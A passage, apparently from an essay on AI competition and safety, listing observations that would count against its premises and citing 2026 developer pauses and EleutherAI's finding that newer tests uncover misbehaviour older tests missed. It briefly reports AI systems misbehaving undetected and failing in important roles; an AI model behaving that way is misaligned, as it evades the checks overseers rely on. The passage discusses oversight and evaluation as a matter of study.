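- Companies or countries slow down alone after a serious warning, and wait until they have fixed the cause even if rivals overtake them.
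- People take important jobs away from AI systems that have failed, and the companies or armies that do this don't lose much by it.
- New ways of testing AI stop finding misbehaviour that older tests missed.

The first two would count against premise 3, because they would suggest that competition doesn't reduce safety much. In the second case, though, developers might all be taking the same poor precautions for reasons other than competition, which would weaken the case against competition without making anyone safer.

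The third and fourth would count against premise 4 as well. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a small step towards the third, but neither company waited long enough to lose the lead. A company accepting second place for the sake of safety would be much stronger evidence. The AI2040 roadmap calls this option "self immolation" and says a company is quite unlikely to choose it.

The last observation would suggest that developers had found most of what was wrong with their systems and had a fair chance of fixing it. That hasn't happened yet. EleutherAI found signs in Anthropic's published reports that newer tests still uncover more misbehaviour in the same models. It wants developers to keep their old models, the tests, and records of how people used the models, so that researchers can later check how much misbehaviour went unnoticed.
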